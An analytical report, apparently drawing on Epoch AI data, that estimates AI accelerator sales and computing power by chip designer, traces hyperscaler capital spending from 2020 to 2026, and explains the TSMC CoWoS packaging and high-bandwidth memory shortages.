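AMD reports revenue from its Instinct AI processors together with revenue from ordinary server processors. It disclosed that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024 and that sales of the MI300 series passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. You et al. estimate the other quarters of 2024 from these two figures. They had no such totals for 2025, so they assume that Instinct's share of AMD's data-center revenue varied between 25 and 53 percent from quarter to quarter.

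For Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, You and colleagues use analysts' estimates of chip numbers instead of a revenue model. SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips for 2025 and the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, but the US Commerce Department estimated only 200,000. The department's figure may exclude chips with imported dies or memory, which Huawei had also used. You and colleagues estimate 800,000 chips, equal to about 530,000 H100e. Even a large error in this estimate would have little effect on the world total, because Nvidia added more than 530,000 H100e every month in 2025.

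The database also spreads each year's Huawei chips evenly over the four quarters, so its figures show a sudden rise in January 2025 that probably didn't happen. A later version of the database, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, adds a second Chinese designer, Cambricon, based on the number of chips given in that company's annual report.

### Why other counts differ

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 1.3 million AI chips in 2023 and 3.8 million in 2024. Other counts can differ widely without contradicting these, because analysts include different products. These estimates cover only Nvidia's main AI chips and exclude the L40, for which one analyst forecast sales of $2 billion to $3 billion in 2023. A count of every graphics processor sold to data centers would therefore be higher.

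Sales figures also depend on what counts as a chip. Huang's presentation put Blackwell sales at 6 million because he counted each die as a separate processor. Each Blackwell package contains two dies, so the figure to compare with the 4 million Hoppers is 3 million packages.

For 2024, Reuters reported an analysts' estimate of about 1 million H20s, and the quarterly figures in Epoch AI's database add up to 963,000. The two estimates are close but hardly independent, since both are based on similar revenue and a price of about $12,000 per chip. The number of chips can also be a poor measure of computing power. The H20 made up a quarter of Nvidia's chips in 2024 but only 4 percent of the computing power they added.

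The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon installed 1.3 million of its own AI chips in 2024, but it did not separate the old models from the new. Epoch AI's January 2026 figures put the total at 1.5 million, a third of them Trainium2s. Omdia's 1.3 million chips would equal about 250,000 H100e if all were older models and about 880,000 if all were Trainium2s.

In early 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley forecast that Amazon would produce 1.1 million to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year, based on the chip-packaging capacity reserved at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. You and colleagues considered this too low and estimated 2 million, but Amazon's later disclosure suggests that Morgan Stanley's forecast was closer.

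Estimates of total spending agree more closely. *Narrative* (2026), by the semiconductor research firm TechInsights, puts the market for AI processors and accelerator cards at $58 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Multiplying the chip counts in Epoch AI's January 2026 database by approximate prices gives about $51 billion. The TechInsights figure also includes central processors for AI, which would explain at least part of the difference.

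TechInsights expected the market to grow 35 percent a year in value until 2030, but only 18 percent a year in units. Its forecast for value already looks low. The company expected the market to exceed $500 billion by 2028, and Nvidia's data-center revenue alone was $272 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2027.

### The total and Google's share

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a world total of more than 15 million H100e when the database opened in January 2026. By the end of that month, after the TPU revision, the database's figures totaled about 18.1 million. Completing the data for the fourth quarter of 2025 adds about 3.1 million, and the Trainium2 correction removes 0.7 million. The resulting total of 20.5 million is close to Epoch AI's later estimate of roughly 20 million.

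Nvidia added about 1.1 million H100e of computing power in 2023, 3.3 million in 2024 and 8.9 million in 2025. The 2023 surge accounts for 8 percent of the computing power Nvidia sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. It still matters because it raised the level from which later sales grew.

Between the first and fourth quarters of 2023, the computing power Google added each quarter rose 3.4-fold, while the amount Nvidia added rose 4.9-fold. Google's additions fell from 27 percent of Nvidia's to 19 percent over that period. By the fourth quarter of 2025 they had risen to 33 percent of Nvidia's and, according to Voronoi's figures, made up 22 percent of the five designers' total. Nvidia accounted for 65.5 percent, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei for the rest.

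In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That was twice the computing power shipped in the previous quarter and 2.5 times that shipped in the third quarter of 2025. The computing power added by all chip designers combined grew at about the same rate over the year, so Google's share probably stayed about the same after rising in 2025. Shipments in the second quarter of 2026 had been only slightly above those at the end of 2025, so Google's share can't be judged reliably from a single quarter.

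Google's purchases are also becoming harder to estimate from Broadcom's revenue. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has started shipping a chip for OpenAI, so its revenue from custom processors now comes from more customers.

Epoch AI's database covers chips designed by Nvidia from early 2022 and Google from late 2022, but those designed by Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from January 2024. In the January 2026 edition, those last three companies add about 232,000 H100e to the first quarter of 2024, a third as much as Nvidia and Google together. Total additions therefore jump in that quarter partly because the database includes more companies, so comparisons with earlier totals need care.

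Epoch AI thinks the effect on its estimated growth rate is likely minimal, because the three designers made up less than 10 percent of production as of early 2024. That figure holds for all the chips counted up to then, but their share was 25 percent in the first quarter of 2024 alone. The later cut to the Trainium2 estimate reduces the problem but does not remove it. Nvidia's additions alone give a more reliable comparison between 2023 and later years.

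## What the largest buyers spent

In 2023, Nvidia's data-center revenue tripled while the combined investment of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta fell slightly. So, as a group, these companies bought more AI chips by spending less on other things. Their budgets began to grow quickly only in 2024. A company can shift only a limited amount of its existing budget to AI chips, but it can keep enlarging the budget for as long as it has the money.

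### Yearly totals

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as land, buildings and servers. The capex totals below come from a chart by the investment company Vanguard, *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The Nvidia figures are the company's data-center revenue for the fiscal years that mostly cover the same calendar years.

| Year | Hyperscaler capex ($ billion) | Growth factor | Nvidia data-center revenue ($ billion) | Nvidia revenue ÷ capex |
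|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | | 6.7 | 7% |
| 2021 | 131 | 1.35x | 10.6 | 8% |
| 2022 | 159 | 1.21x | 15.0 | 9% |
| 2023 | 154 | 0.97x | 47.5 | 31% |
| 2024 | 241 | 1.56x | 115.2 | 48% |
| 2025 | 416 | 1.73x | 193.7 | 47% |

The last column is higher than the share of hyperscalers' capex that went to Nvidia, because Nvidia also sells to other customers. The two should still rise and fall together if hyperscalers buy a fairly steady proportion of Nvidia's products.

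Vanguard's total for 2025 matches the four-hyperscaler total in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, an annual review from Charles Fitzgerald's blog on technology investment. The blog's total for 2024 is slightly higher than Vanguard's, at $251 billion. In the next table, each company's capex for 2023 and 2024 is calculated from the blog's 2025 figures and growth rates. The last column lists the companies' forecasts as of late October 2026, which Fitzgerald (2026) collected in *Follow the CAPEX*. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

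| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | | 83.7 | 134.7 | 220 |
| Amazon's cloud division (AWS) only | about 27 | 53.3 | 96.5 | |
| Microsoft | 41.3 | 75.6 | 118 | 170 |
| Alphabet | 32.3 | 52.6 | 91.5 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 28.0 | 39.2 | 72.2 | 135–145 |
| Four companies | | 251 | 416 | 720–740 |

S&P Global (2026) calculates that the four companies and Oracle accounted for 30 percent of all capex by companies in the S&P 500 stock index in 2025, up from 13 percent in 2020.

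### Where the money came from in 2023

In Alphabet's *2022 Q4 Earnings Call*, in early 2023, finance chief Ruth Porat said she expected capital spending to stay about the same that year, with more going to technical infrastructure, such as data centers and servers, and less to offices. When an analyst asked about AI, Porat replied that the extra infrastructure would support the whole company, particularly its cloud business, and was not only for AI. According to Platformonomics, Google skipped its usual cycle of replacing equipment in the years before 2024.

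Meta was already cutting costs in 2022, when it started to restructure its offices and data centers. In July 2023 it lowered its capex forecast for the year from $30–33 billion to $27–30 billion. It attributed the change to savings, particularly on non-AI servers, and to project and delivery delays that had pushed some spending into 2024 (Meta, 2023). Its capex in the second quarter of 2023 was $6.35 billion, down from about $7.7 billion a year earlier. Meta still expected to spend more in 2024, largely to support its work on AI.

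AWS also reduced its capex in 2023, for the first time in the blog's records. Microsoft, which had a partnership with OpenAI, raised its capex by 45 percent, or about $13 billion. Total capex for all four companies fell by $5 billion, so the other three together must have cut theirs by roughly $18 billion.

Nvidia's data-center revenue rose by $32.5 billion that year. If the four hyperscalers accounted for half of the increase, they spent about $16 billion more on Nvidia's products. Because their total capex fell by $5 billion, they would then have cut other spending by about $21 billion, or 13 percent of their 2022 capex. The half share is an assumption, but it is plausible given Epoch AI's estimate that these four companies and Oracle owned 63 percent of the world's AI computing power in the first quarter of 2024, a figure that includes Google's own chips.

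This doesn't prove that redirected money paid for most of Nvidia's growth in 2023. Microsoft's extra $13 billion, which was new money, equals about 40 percent of the increase in Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's other customers, such as smaller cloud companies, may also have paid with newly raised money. The evidence for a budget shift is strong for Alphabet, for Meta, and for the hyperscalers as a group, but weak for Nvidia's customers as a whole.

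The 2023 total could also be too low because companies count cash capex when they pay, so some chips that arrived in late 2023 may appear in the 2024 figures. Meta's accounts show no sign of this in the first half of 2023. At the end of June it owed $3.8 billion for property and equipment, down from $4.5 billion a year earlier. But Nvidia's sales had only just begun to surge, and unpaid bills may have grown later in the year.

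### When the shift ended

The table splits growth in Nvidia's revenue into two factors that multiply together, growth in hyperscaler capex and growth in the ratio of Nvidia's revenue to that capex.

| Year | Growth of Nvidia's revenue | Growth of capex | Growth of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.2x | 0.97x | 3.3x |
| 2024 | 2.4x | 1.56x | 1.55x |
| 2025 | 1.7x | 1.73x | 0.97x |

In 2023 the whole increase came from the ratio. In 2024 budgets and the ratio contributed about equally, so spending kept shifting toward accelerators for a second year while budgets began to grow. By 2025 the ratio had stopped rising, and Nvidia's revenue grew at about the same pace as its largest customers' budgets. Using the blog's higher total for 2024 barely changes this, since capex would then have grown 1.63x in 2024 and 1.66x in 2025.

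The ratio rose again in 2026 because Nvidia's sales to customers other than hyperscalers grew much faster than the four companies' capex. Its sales to hyperscalers in the quarter ending in October were 71 percent higher than a year earlier, while the four companies' capex in the quarter ending in September was up 84 percent. Those sales equaled about 29 percent of capex, slightly less than a year earlier, though the quarters end a month apart and Nvidia may define hyperscalers differently.

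A company with a fixed budget can spend more on accelerators by giving them a larger share of it, but only up to a limit. Raising the share from 10 percent to 30 percent triples spending on accelerators. Tripling it again would take 90 percent of the budget and leave almost nothing for buildings, power equipment and other servers. In practice the limit is much lower. According to Fitzgerald, Alphabet spent about 65 percent of its technical infrastructure investment on servers and networking in the third quarter of 2026, and the remaining 35 percent on data centers. Even if accelerators made up only half of the server and networking spending, Alphabet could at most double their share without cutting its data-center construction.

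Hyperscaler capex grew by an average of 1.28x a year from 2020 to 2022 and 1.64x a year from 2023 to 2025. If it had kept growing at the old rate, a one-time rise in the share spent on accelerators would have caused only a one-time jump in accelerator spending. The faster rate is close to the 1.62x a year at which Nvidia's data-center revenue was already growing before the boom. Spending on Nvidia's chips could grow that fast then because they started as a small part of customers' budgets and took up an increasing share. Now that the share has stopped rising, budgets must grow 1.6x a year just to keep accelerator spending growing at its old rate.

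### Growth since the release of GPT-4

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* reported that the four companies and Oracle together spent nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

The companies define capex differently in their announcements, so Epoch AI built its own series from their filings with the US securities regulator. For each quarter, it added cash payments for property and equipment to the value of new finance leases, which are long-term rentals that accountants treat much like purchases on credit. Where a company did not report new leases directly, Epoch AI estimated them from related figures. It also matched each of Oracle's fiscal quarters to the calendar quarter it overlapped most.

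They then fitted a constant growth rate to spending from the second quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025. They found growth of 72 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 66 to 78 percent, which multiplies spending by about 3.9 over those two and a half years. Leases make little difference to the trend. Epoch AI later fitted cash payments alone, up to the first quarter of 2026, and found growth of about 70 percent a year.

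The measured growth rate depends on the starting date. Alphabet held its capex steady in 2023 and AWS and Meta cut theirs, so part of the growth since the second quarter of that year is recovery from a low point. In Vanguard's totals, capex grew an average of 64 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, but 38 percent a year from 2022 to 2025.

If capex had kept growing 1.28x a year after 2022, it would have reached $204 billion in 2023, $261 billion in 2024 and $334 billion in 2025. Actual spending was below that path in 2023 and 2024 but about 25 percent above it in 2025, and the companies' forecasts for 2026 would put it about 70 percent above. The 1.28x rate is uncertain because it comes from only two years of growth during the pandemic. Still, the hyperscalers' budgets seem to have risen clearly above their earlier trend about two years after Nvidia's revenue did.

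### Spending in 2026

Epoch AI projected that the five companies would spend $770 billion in 2026 if the trend continued. At the time, company statements and analysts' forecasts pointed to slower growth. The four largest companies have since raised their combined spending plans from at least $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October. The five would reach the projection if Oracle spent $30–50 billion.

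The midpoint of the October forecasts is 1.75 times what the four companies spent in 2025, compared with growth by a factor of 1.66 to 1.73 the year before. Fitzgerald found that the four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter. Amazon's and Alphabet's capital spending had more than doubled in a year, and Meta's had risen 80 percent. The total implies that Microsoft's rose by about 30 percent.

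Accounting and prices can change Microsoft's capex forecasts without changing the amount of equipment. In April 2026 the company expected to spend roughly $190 billion in the calendar year, including about $25 billion due to higher component prices. In July it lowered the forecast to $175 billion. *Over $700 Billion for 2026*, an industry guide, attributes the cut to Microsoft assuming that its data centers and offices will last 25 years instead of 15. A lease that covers most of a building's useful life generally counts as a finance lease, which is included in capex, so assuming a longer life takes some leases out of the figure. In October Microsoft lowered its forecast again, to $170 billion, because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

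Higher component prices accounted for about 13 percent of Microsoft's April spending forecast. If the other three companies faced similar increases, the amount of equipment all four buy would grow only about 1.5x in 2026, while their spending grew 1.75x.

In July, Alphabet raised its spending forecast from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, mainly because suppliers were delivering capacity sooner. Some of the increase may therefore be spending that would otherwise have come in 2027.

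### What capex includes and omits

Capex is a poor measure of spending on AI chips in any single year because it also includes land, buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers, and in Amazon's case warehouses and delivery vehicles. About $38 billion of Amazon's capex in 2025 was outside AWS. The research firm CreditSights estimates that about 75 percent of hyperscaler capex in 2026 will pay for AI infrastructure, according to Silicon Canals. At the midpoint of the October forecasts for the four companies, that would be almost $550 billion, but AI infrastructure includes more than chips.

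The companies partly disclose how their spending is split between buildings and equipment. Microsoft's capital spending was $45.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026, according to a Chinese news report on its results (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*). About three-quarters went on short-lived assets, mainly graphics processors and central processors. Alphabet's 65 percent covers all servers and networking equipment, so neither figure shows spending on AI accelerators alone.

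The companies' capex figures are hard to compare or add together because they treat leases differently. Microsoft includes new finance leases, which made up $29 billion, or about a quarter, of its 2025 spending. FactSet (2026) notes that Microsoft's forecast was higher than analysts' estimates because it included items such as finance leases. Meta (2026) instead includes the principal it repays on finance leases each period, so it counts leased equipment gradually. Alphabet and Oracle report only cash payments.

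Even Epoch AI's series omits operating leases, which are ordinary rentals, so it understates the capacity that the companies control. Joint ventures can have the same effect. Meta owns 20 percent of data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. It will pay rent on the Texas facility from 2028 and the Louisiana one from 2029. Meta will use the buildings, but most of their construction cost will never appear in its capex.

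A company may also pay for land and construction well before it installs the first server, so capex can rise a year or more ahead of chip purchases. A temporary rise in spending on buildings could therefore lower the share that goes to chips in one year and raise it in the next. Platformonomics points out that Google took more than a year after ChatGPT's release to speed up its construction substantially.

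### Other buyers

Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter of the world total, roughly five million H100 equivalents, and Meta about a tenth. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together owned roughly 35 percent.

Oracle spends much less than the other four. Amazon and Microsoft each raised their annual capex in 2025 by about as much as Oracle had spent in its entire history, according to Platformonomics. But for each dollar of revenue, Oracle invests 3.7 times as much in infrastructure as AWS does.

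Hyperscalers use some of the chips that smaller cloud companies buy. From late 2025, Meta signed large contracts for computing capacity with CoreWeave, Oracle and Google, and Epoch AI expects Meta to use much more AI compute than it owns as that capacity becomes available. Meta's payments under such contracts are mostly running costs, so its capital spending increasingly understates its demand for chips.

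Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built its own data centers instead of relying mainly on the large cloud providers. Its two Colossus sites in Memphis, Tennessee, held about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, about 3 percent of all the computing power sold by then. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of the first site and part of the second to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

Governments are now minor buyers of AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that companies' share of the computing power in the machines it tracked rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025.

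OpenAI and Anthropic influence the market mainly by renting computing power. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's bill for 2025 was reportedly just over 40 percent of OpenAI's. Adding these sums to the hyperscalers' capital spending would count many of the same chips twice, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google buy the chips and then charge the AI developers for using them.

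OpenAI's contracts help explain why cloud companies enlarged their budgets, but OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Much of Google's and Meta's remaining capacity serves cloud customers or runs the systems that choose which ads and posts users see.

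Announcements of future projects are weaker evidence of spending than capex or rental payments. OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and others announced Stargate, a data-center project, with plans to invest $100 billion immediately and $500 billion over time. Musk claimed the investors did not have the money, according to *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise*. The partners' actual spending will appear in their accounts as they pay for sites and equipment, and some of it will already be included in Oracle's capex.

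## The shortage of advanced chip packaging

From mid-2023, buyers wanted more AI accelerators than Nvidia could deliver. The main obstacle was packaging, a late step in manufacturing that joins a processor to its memory and to the contacts that connect it to the rest of a server. TSMC, which makes nearly all advanced AI chips, could produce enough processors but could not package them fast enough. Its packaging method for AI chips is called CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.

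### How CoWoS works

Manufacturers used to make a processor as a single piece of silicon. Many advanced chips now consist of several dies made separately and joined later, as SiliconANGLE's *TSMC says chip packaging shortage is constraining processor supply* (2023) explains. An H100 has one large processor die with stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. Each stack has more than a thousand data lines, too many for the wiring of an ordinary circuit board.

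TSMC solves this with an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon with very fine wiring on its surface and vertical connections through it. TSMC makes many interposers on a silicon wafer. In the chip-on-wafer step, it places processor dies and memory stacks on top of them. It then cuts the wafer into pieces and mounts each one on a substrate, a small board with coarser contacts that fit the server's circuit board.

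The short, dense wiring lets data move between memory and processor at very high speed. According to HotHardware's *TSMC Candidly Explains Why It Can't Keep Up*, large data-center processors could hardly reach the memory bandwidth they need without this kind of packaging. Nvidia can't sell an H100 until the processor die has been packaged this way, however many dies it has in stock.

### Why capacity was small in early 2023

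Before the boom, TSMC had little reason to build more CoWoS packaging lines. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's quarterly sales of AI chips fell by about a third between mid-2022 and early 2023. In TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), chief executive C. C. Wei said server AI processors made up about 6 percent of the company's revenue. Packaging also earned a slightly lower profit margin than TSMC's other work.

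TSMC's chairman Mark Liu said in September 2023 that demand for CoWoS had suddenly tripled, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023). TrendForce is a Taiwanese market research firm whose news service summarises the local press.

TSMC needed both machines and floor space to expand, and equipment suppliers received urgent orders. TrendForce reported that TSMC's Longtan plant mostly did another kind of packaging and had little room to grow, so most of the new CoWoS capacity went to a plant in Zhunan. At a third plant, in Taichung, TSMC was expanding the substrate step first and planned to add chip-on-wafer capacity the following year.

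### From wafers to accelerators

Analysts measure packaging capacity in wafers per month. The number of accelerators it allows is

accelerators = wafers × packages per wafer × yield

where yield is the share of packages that work.

The number of packages that fit on a wafer depends on the size of the interposer, which chipmakers measure in reticles. One reticle is the largest area that a standard lithography machine can print in a single exposure, 26 by 33 millimetres. The H100's processor die fills almost a whole reticle, and its memory needs nearly as much space again, so it is reasonable to assume that the interposer measures two reticles, or 33 by 52 millimetres.

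A wafer 300 millimetres across fits 28 such interposers on a straight grid that leaves a 3-millimetre rim. It has enough area for 41, but rectangles waste space at the edge of a circle. If 95 percent of the interposers work, which is also an assumption, the average wafer yields about 27 H100s.

Wccftech's *TSMC Boosts AI Packaging Capacity To 15,000 Wafers Per Month Says Report*, from about late 2023, cites supply-chain sources who put Nvidia's share of CoWoS capacity at 40 percent. That share would be 6,000 wafers a month, enough for about 480,000 chips a quarter. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia sold 466,000 chips in the fourth quarter of 2023.

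A full-year check gives a slightly lower figure. Analysts cited by TrendForce expected TSMC to produce 110,000 CoWoS "units" in 2023. These must be wafers, because Nvidia alone sold 1.3 million chips. If Nvidia's share was 40 percent, its wafers would yield about 1.2 million chips, close to the number it sold. But Nvidia's share is uncertain, and some chips were packaged in the quarter before they were sold.

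In mid-2023, T0@st's news article *TSMC Planning Advanced Packaging Capacity Expansion due to Increased Demand* cited a DigiTimes report that TSMC's lines were full and that it would supply Nvidia with an extra 10,000 CoWoS wafers. At 27 chips per wafer, that one allocation would hold about a fifth of all the AI chips Nvidia sold that year.

### Blackwell's larger packages

A Blackwell chip takes up more of a wafer than an H100 because it has a second processor die and extra memory. The table assumes an area of 3.3 reticles, or about 52 by 54 millimetres, and the same 95 percent yield.

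| | H100 | Blackwell (B200 or B300) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed area in reticles | 2 | 3.3 |
| Packages that fit on a wafer | 28 | 16 |
| Working chips from 10,000 wafers | 266,000 | 152,000 |
| Computing power from 10,000 wafers (H100e) | 266,000 | 385,000 |

A wafer of Blackwell packages holds 43 percent fewer chips than a wafer of H100s but about 45 percent more computing power.

This helps explain why Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, even though TSMC had added a lot of packaging capacity. By the same calculation, the number of wafers needed for Nvidia's sales rose from about 40,000 to 64,000 a quarter.

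Blackwell also required a new version of the process, CoWoS-L, which replaces the single large silicon interposer with small silicon bridges set into another material. TechPowerUp reported in 2024 that, because of the time needed for testing, Nvidia would not ship large volumes until the fourth quarter of that year or the first quarter of 2025. That forecast was accurate. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 201,000 B200s in the fourth quarter and 521,000 in the first quarter of 2025. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, had expected TSMC to start moving to CoWoS-L only in late 2025, but by early that year Blackwell probably took up more than half of Nvidia's packaging wafers.

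Packages are still getting larger. In October 2026 Wei said TSMC was producing packages of five reticles and planned to reach nine and eventually 14, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. A 14-reticle package would have seven times the area of the one assumed here for the H100. TSMC will have to keep adding wafers to make the same number of accelerators, though each accelerator will contain more silicon.

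### Estimates of TSMC's capacity

TSMC has described the growth of its CoWoS capacity but has not disclosed the number of wafers. AnandTech reported that the company announced plans at a 2024 symposium to expand this capacity by more than 60 percent a year until at least 2026. Most of the monthly wafer figures are outside estimates that come from suppliers and investors through the Taiwanese press, including those in TrendForce's *TSMC Set to Expand CoWoS Capacity to Record 75,000 Wafers in 2025* (2025) and *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026).

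| Year | TSMC's own statements | Outside estimates, in wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | About 5,000–7,000 in use, calculated from Nvidia's sales and a 40 percent share |
| 2023 | | 9,000 on average (TrendForce); 15,000 late in the year (Wccftech) |
| 2024 | Twice the 2023 level | 35,000–40,000 (TrendForce); nearly 40,000 at year-end (TechPowerUp) |
| 2025 | Twice the 2024 level | Over 65,000 at year-end (DIGITIMES); 75,000 (TrendForce); 80,000 (TrendForce) |
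| 2026 | More than four times the 2023 level | 100,000–120,000 (late-2024 estimate, TrendForce); 120,000–140,000 (June 2026 estimate, TrendForce) |

The estimates for 2025 and 2026 were forecasts when published, and they are not fully independent because several outlets repeat the same newspaper reports. Some early figures were badly wrong. Supply-chain reports in 2023 predicted that TSMC would reach 30,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, twice the level that Wccftech later reported.

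TSMC expanded packaging capacity faster than it had planned in early 2024. Two doublings would bring capacity to four times the 2023 level by 2025, a year ahead of that plan. The June 2026 estimate is eight or nine times the late-2023 level. Based on the midpoint of each year's range, and the later estimate for 2026, capacity grew about 2.5x in 2024, 1.9x in 2025 and 1.8x in 2026.

DIGITIMES expected two other companies, the packaging specialists ASE and Amkor, to have a combined capacity of 17,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, about a fifth of the total for all three companies.

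### TSMC's forecasts of when the shortage would end

In July 2023 Wei said he expected the shortage to ease in 2024, probably towards the end of the year. According to TechPowerUp's *TSMC Prediction* (2023), Liu said in September that TSMC was meeting about 80 percent of customers' needs and that the shortage should ease in a year and a half, which moved the expected date to early 2025.

The shortage continued past both dates. TechSpot reported that TSMC said in October 2024 it still couldn't keep up with customers, even though it was doubling capacity that year and again the next. According to a summary of its October 2025 earnings call on the Taiwanese investment site StatementDog, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, the company would still be working to narrow the gap in 2026.

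On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* in July 2026, Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. He welcomed EMIB-T, a rival packaging method from Intel, because it would relieve some of the demand on TSMC's packaging and help TSMC sell more processor wafers. Companies rarely welcome a competitor's product, so this is strong evidence that the shortage was real.

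By October 2026 TSMC had not given a new date. Finance chief Wendell Huang said demand for CoWoS remained strong and promised to work with customers to provide enough capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Wei also hinted that TSMC would help customers who chose Intel's method and then could not get enough supply, which could mean he expected TSMC to have some spare capacity.

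Institutional investors put the gap between supply and demand at about 20 percent in June 2026 and expected it to narrow to 10 percent by the end of the year. By Liu's figure, about 20 percent of customers' needs were also unmet in September 2023. If both figures are roughly right, demand for CoWoS grew about as much as capacity did, around eightfold in less than three years.

TSMC expanded more than it had promised, but its forecasts were wrong because it underestimated demand. In July 2023 it expected its sales of AI processors to grow by nearly 50 percent a year for five years, and Liu warned that nobody could extrapolate from the "short-term frenzy" over AI. Nvidia alone sold three times as many AI chips in 2024 as in 2023.

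Customers' orders probably make the gap look larger than it is. Wei said in July 2026 that every customer tried to tell him the truth about its needs, but that the combined total was not believable. TSMC makes its own estimate of demand and checks the progress of customers' data centers to make sure its chips won't end up in storage.

### The supply of processor dies

TSMC's executives repeatedly said in 2023 that the company could make enough processor dies. In July Wei said it had no problem with the front end, where the dies are made, but that CoWoS capacity was very tight. In September Liu said there was no shortage of AI chips themselves, only of CoWoS capacity.

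TSMC's finances suggest that the shortage was in packaging rather than in making the processors themselves. Its factories were running further below full capacity, and it expected revenue to fall by about 10 percent in 2023 because customers in most other markets were cutting orders. Server AI processors made up 6 percent of its revenue, less than the expected fall. Not all of the idle equipment could make H100 dies, which need one of TSMC's most advanced processes. But in July 2023 TSMC lowered its planned investment to the bottom of its $32–36 billion range, which it would probably not have done if it had been short of processor capacity.

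By October 2025, capacity was short for producing AI chip dies as well as for packaging them, according to TSMC. When asked in January 2026 whether electricity would limit AI, TSMC's management said the main bottleneck was the company's own wafer supply, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

Die production is harder to expand quickly. Wei said that developing a new process, building factories for it and raising output takes five to seven years. TSMC was building three more factories for its 3-nanometre process and converting older equipment to it. It raised its planned investment for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion.

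### Packaging and demand in 2023 and 2024

Packaging probably did not limit Nvidia's sales in the first quarter of 2023. TSMC had packaged enough chips for Nvidia to sell about 50% more in the second quarter of 2022. Weak demand and the switch from the A100 to the H100 better explain the low sales.

Packaging began to limit supply when orders surged that spring. Liu estimated that TSMC could fill only 80 percent of its customers' orders. If that was true of Nvidia's orders, full supply would have let Nvidia sell about 580,000 chips in the fourth quarter instead of 466,000. The computing power it added per quarter would then have risen 7.3-fold in a year instead of 5.8-fold. Demand caused the surge in computing power in 2023, but the packaging shortage made it smaller and probably pushed part of it into 2024.

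The effect could have been smaller, because customers who expect a shortage often order more than they need, or larger, if some buyers saw the waiting list and never ordered.

In 2024, the number of chips Nvidia sold grew about as fast as TSMC's packaging capacity. If monthly capacity rose steadily from 15,000 wafers to about 37,500, TSMC could package roughly 315,000 wafers that year, 2.9 times the estimate for 2023. Nvidia's chip sales rose 3.0-fold. A packaging limit would produce such a close match, but TSMC was also building capacity in response to Nvidia's orders, so demand and capacity would have risen together anyway.

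Falling prices suggest that the H100 shortage eased somewhat in 2024. By September, after recent cuts, an H100 cost less than the estimated range for 2023, and sellers have little reason to cut prices while buyers are still queuing. But TSMC was still short of CoWoS capacity in October, when its customers included Nvidia, for Blackwell, and other companies with their own chips.

Nvidia's sales to China are further evidence that H100s had become less scarce. The H20, its weaker chip for that market, also uses high-bandwidth memory and needs about as much packaging as an H100. Nvidia made nearly one million H20s in 2024. If it had used that packaging capacity for H100s instead, it could have charged around twice as much per chip and added about 820,000 H100e, raising its total for the year by a quarter.

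Nvidia would have had a strong incentive to use the packaging capacity for H100s instead of H20s if buyers outside China had wanted all the additional H100s. It may have had other reasons to make the H20, such as keeping its Chinese customers or using processor dies with defects. But if it could have sold every package as an H100, it would have given up a lot of money by making H20s.

The packaging shortage limited accelerator shipments most clearly from mid-2023 to early 2024. It still limited the industry as a whole for the rest of 2024, but demand probably influenced sales of Hopper chips more than packaging did. By late 2025, Epoch AI considered high-bandwidth memory perhaps the tightest limit.

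## The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an accelerator's processor. As TSMC expanded its packaging capacity in 2025, the supply of HBM became the tightest limit on how many accelerators companies could make. That supply is also harder to expand than packaging capacity, because making much more memory requires new factories.

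### How HBM is made

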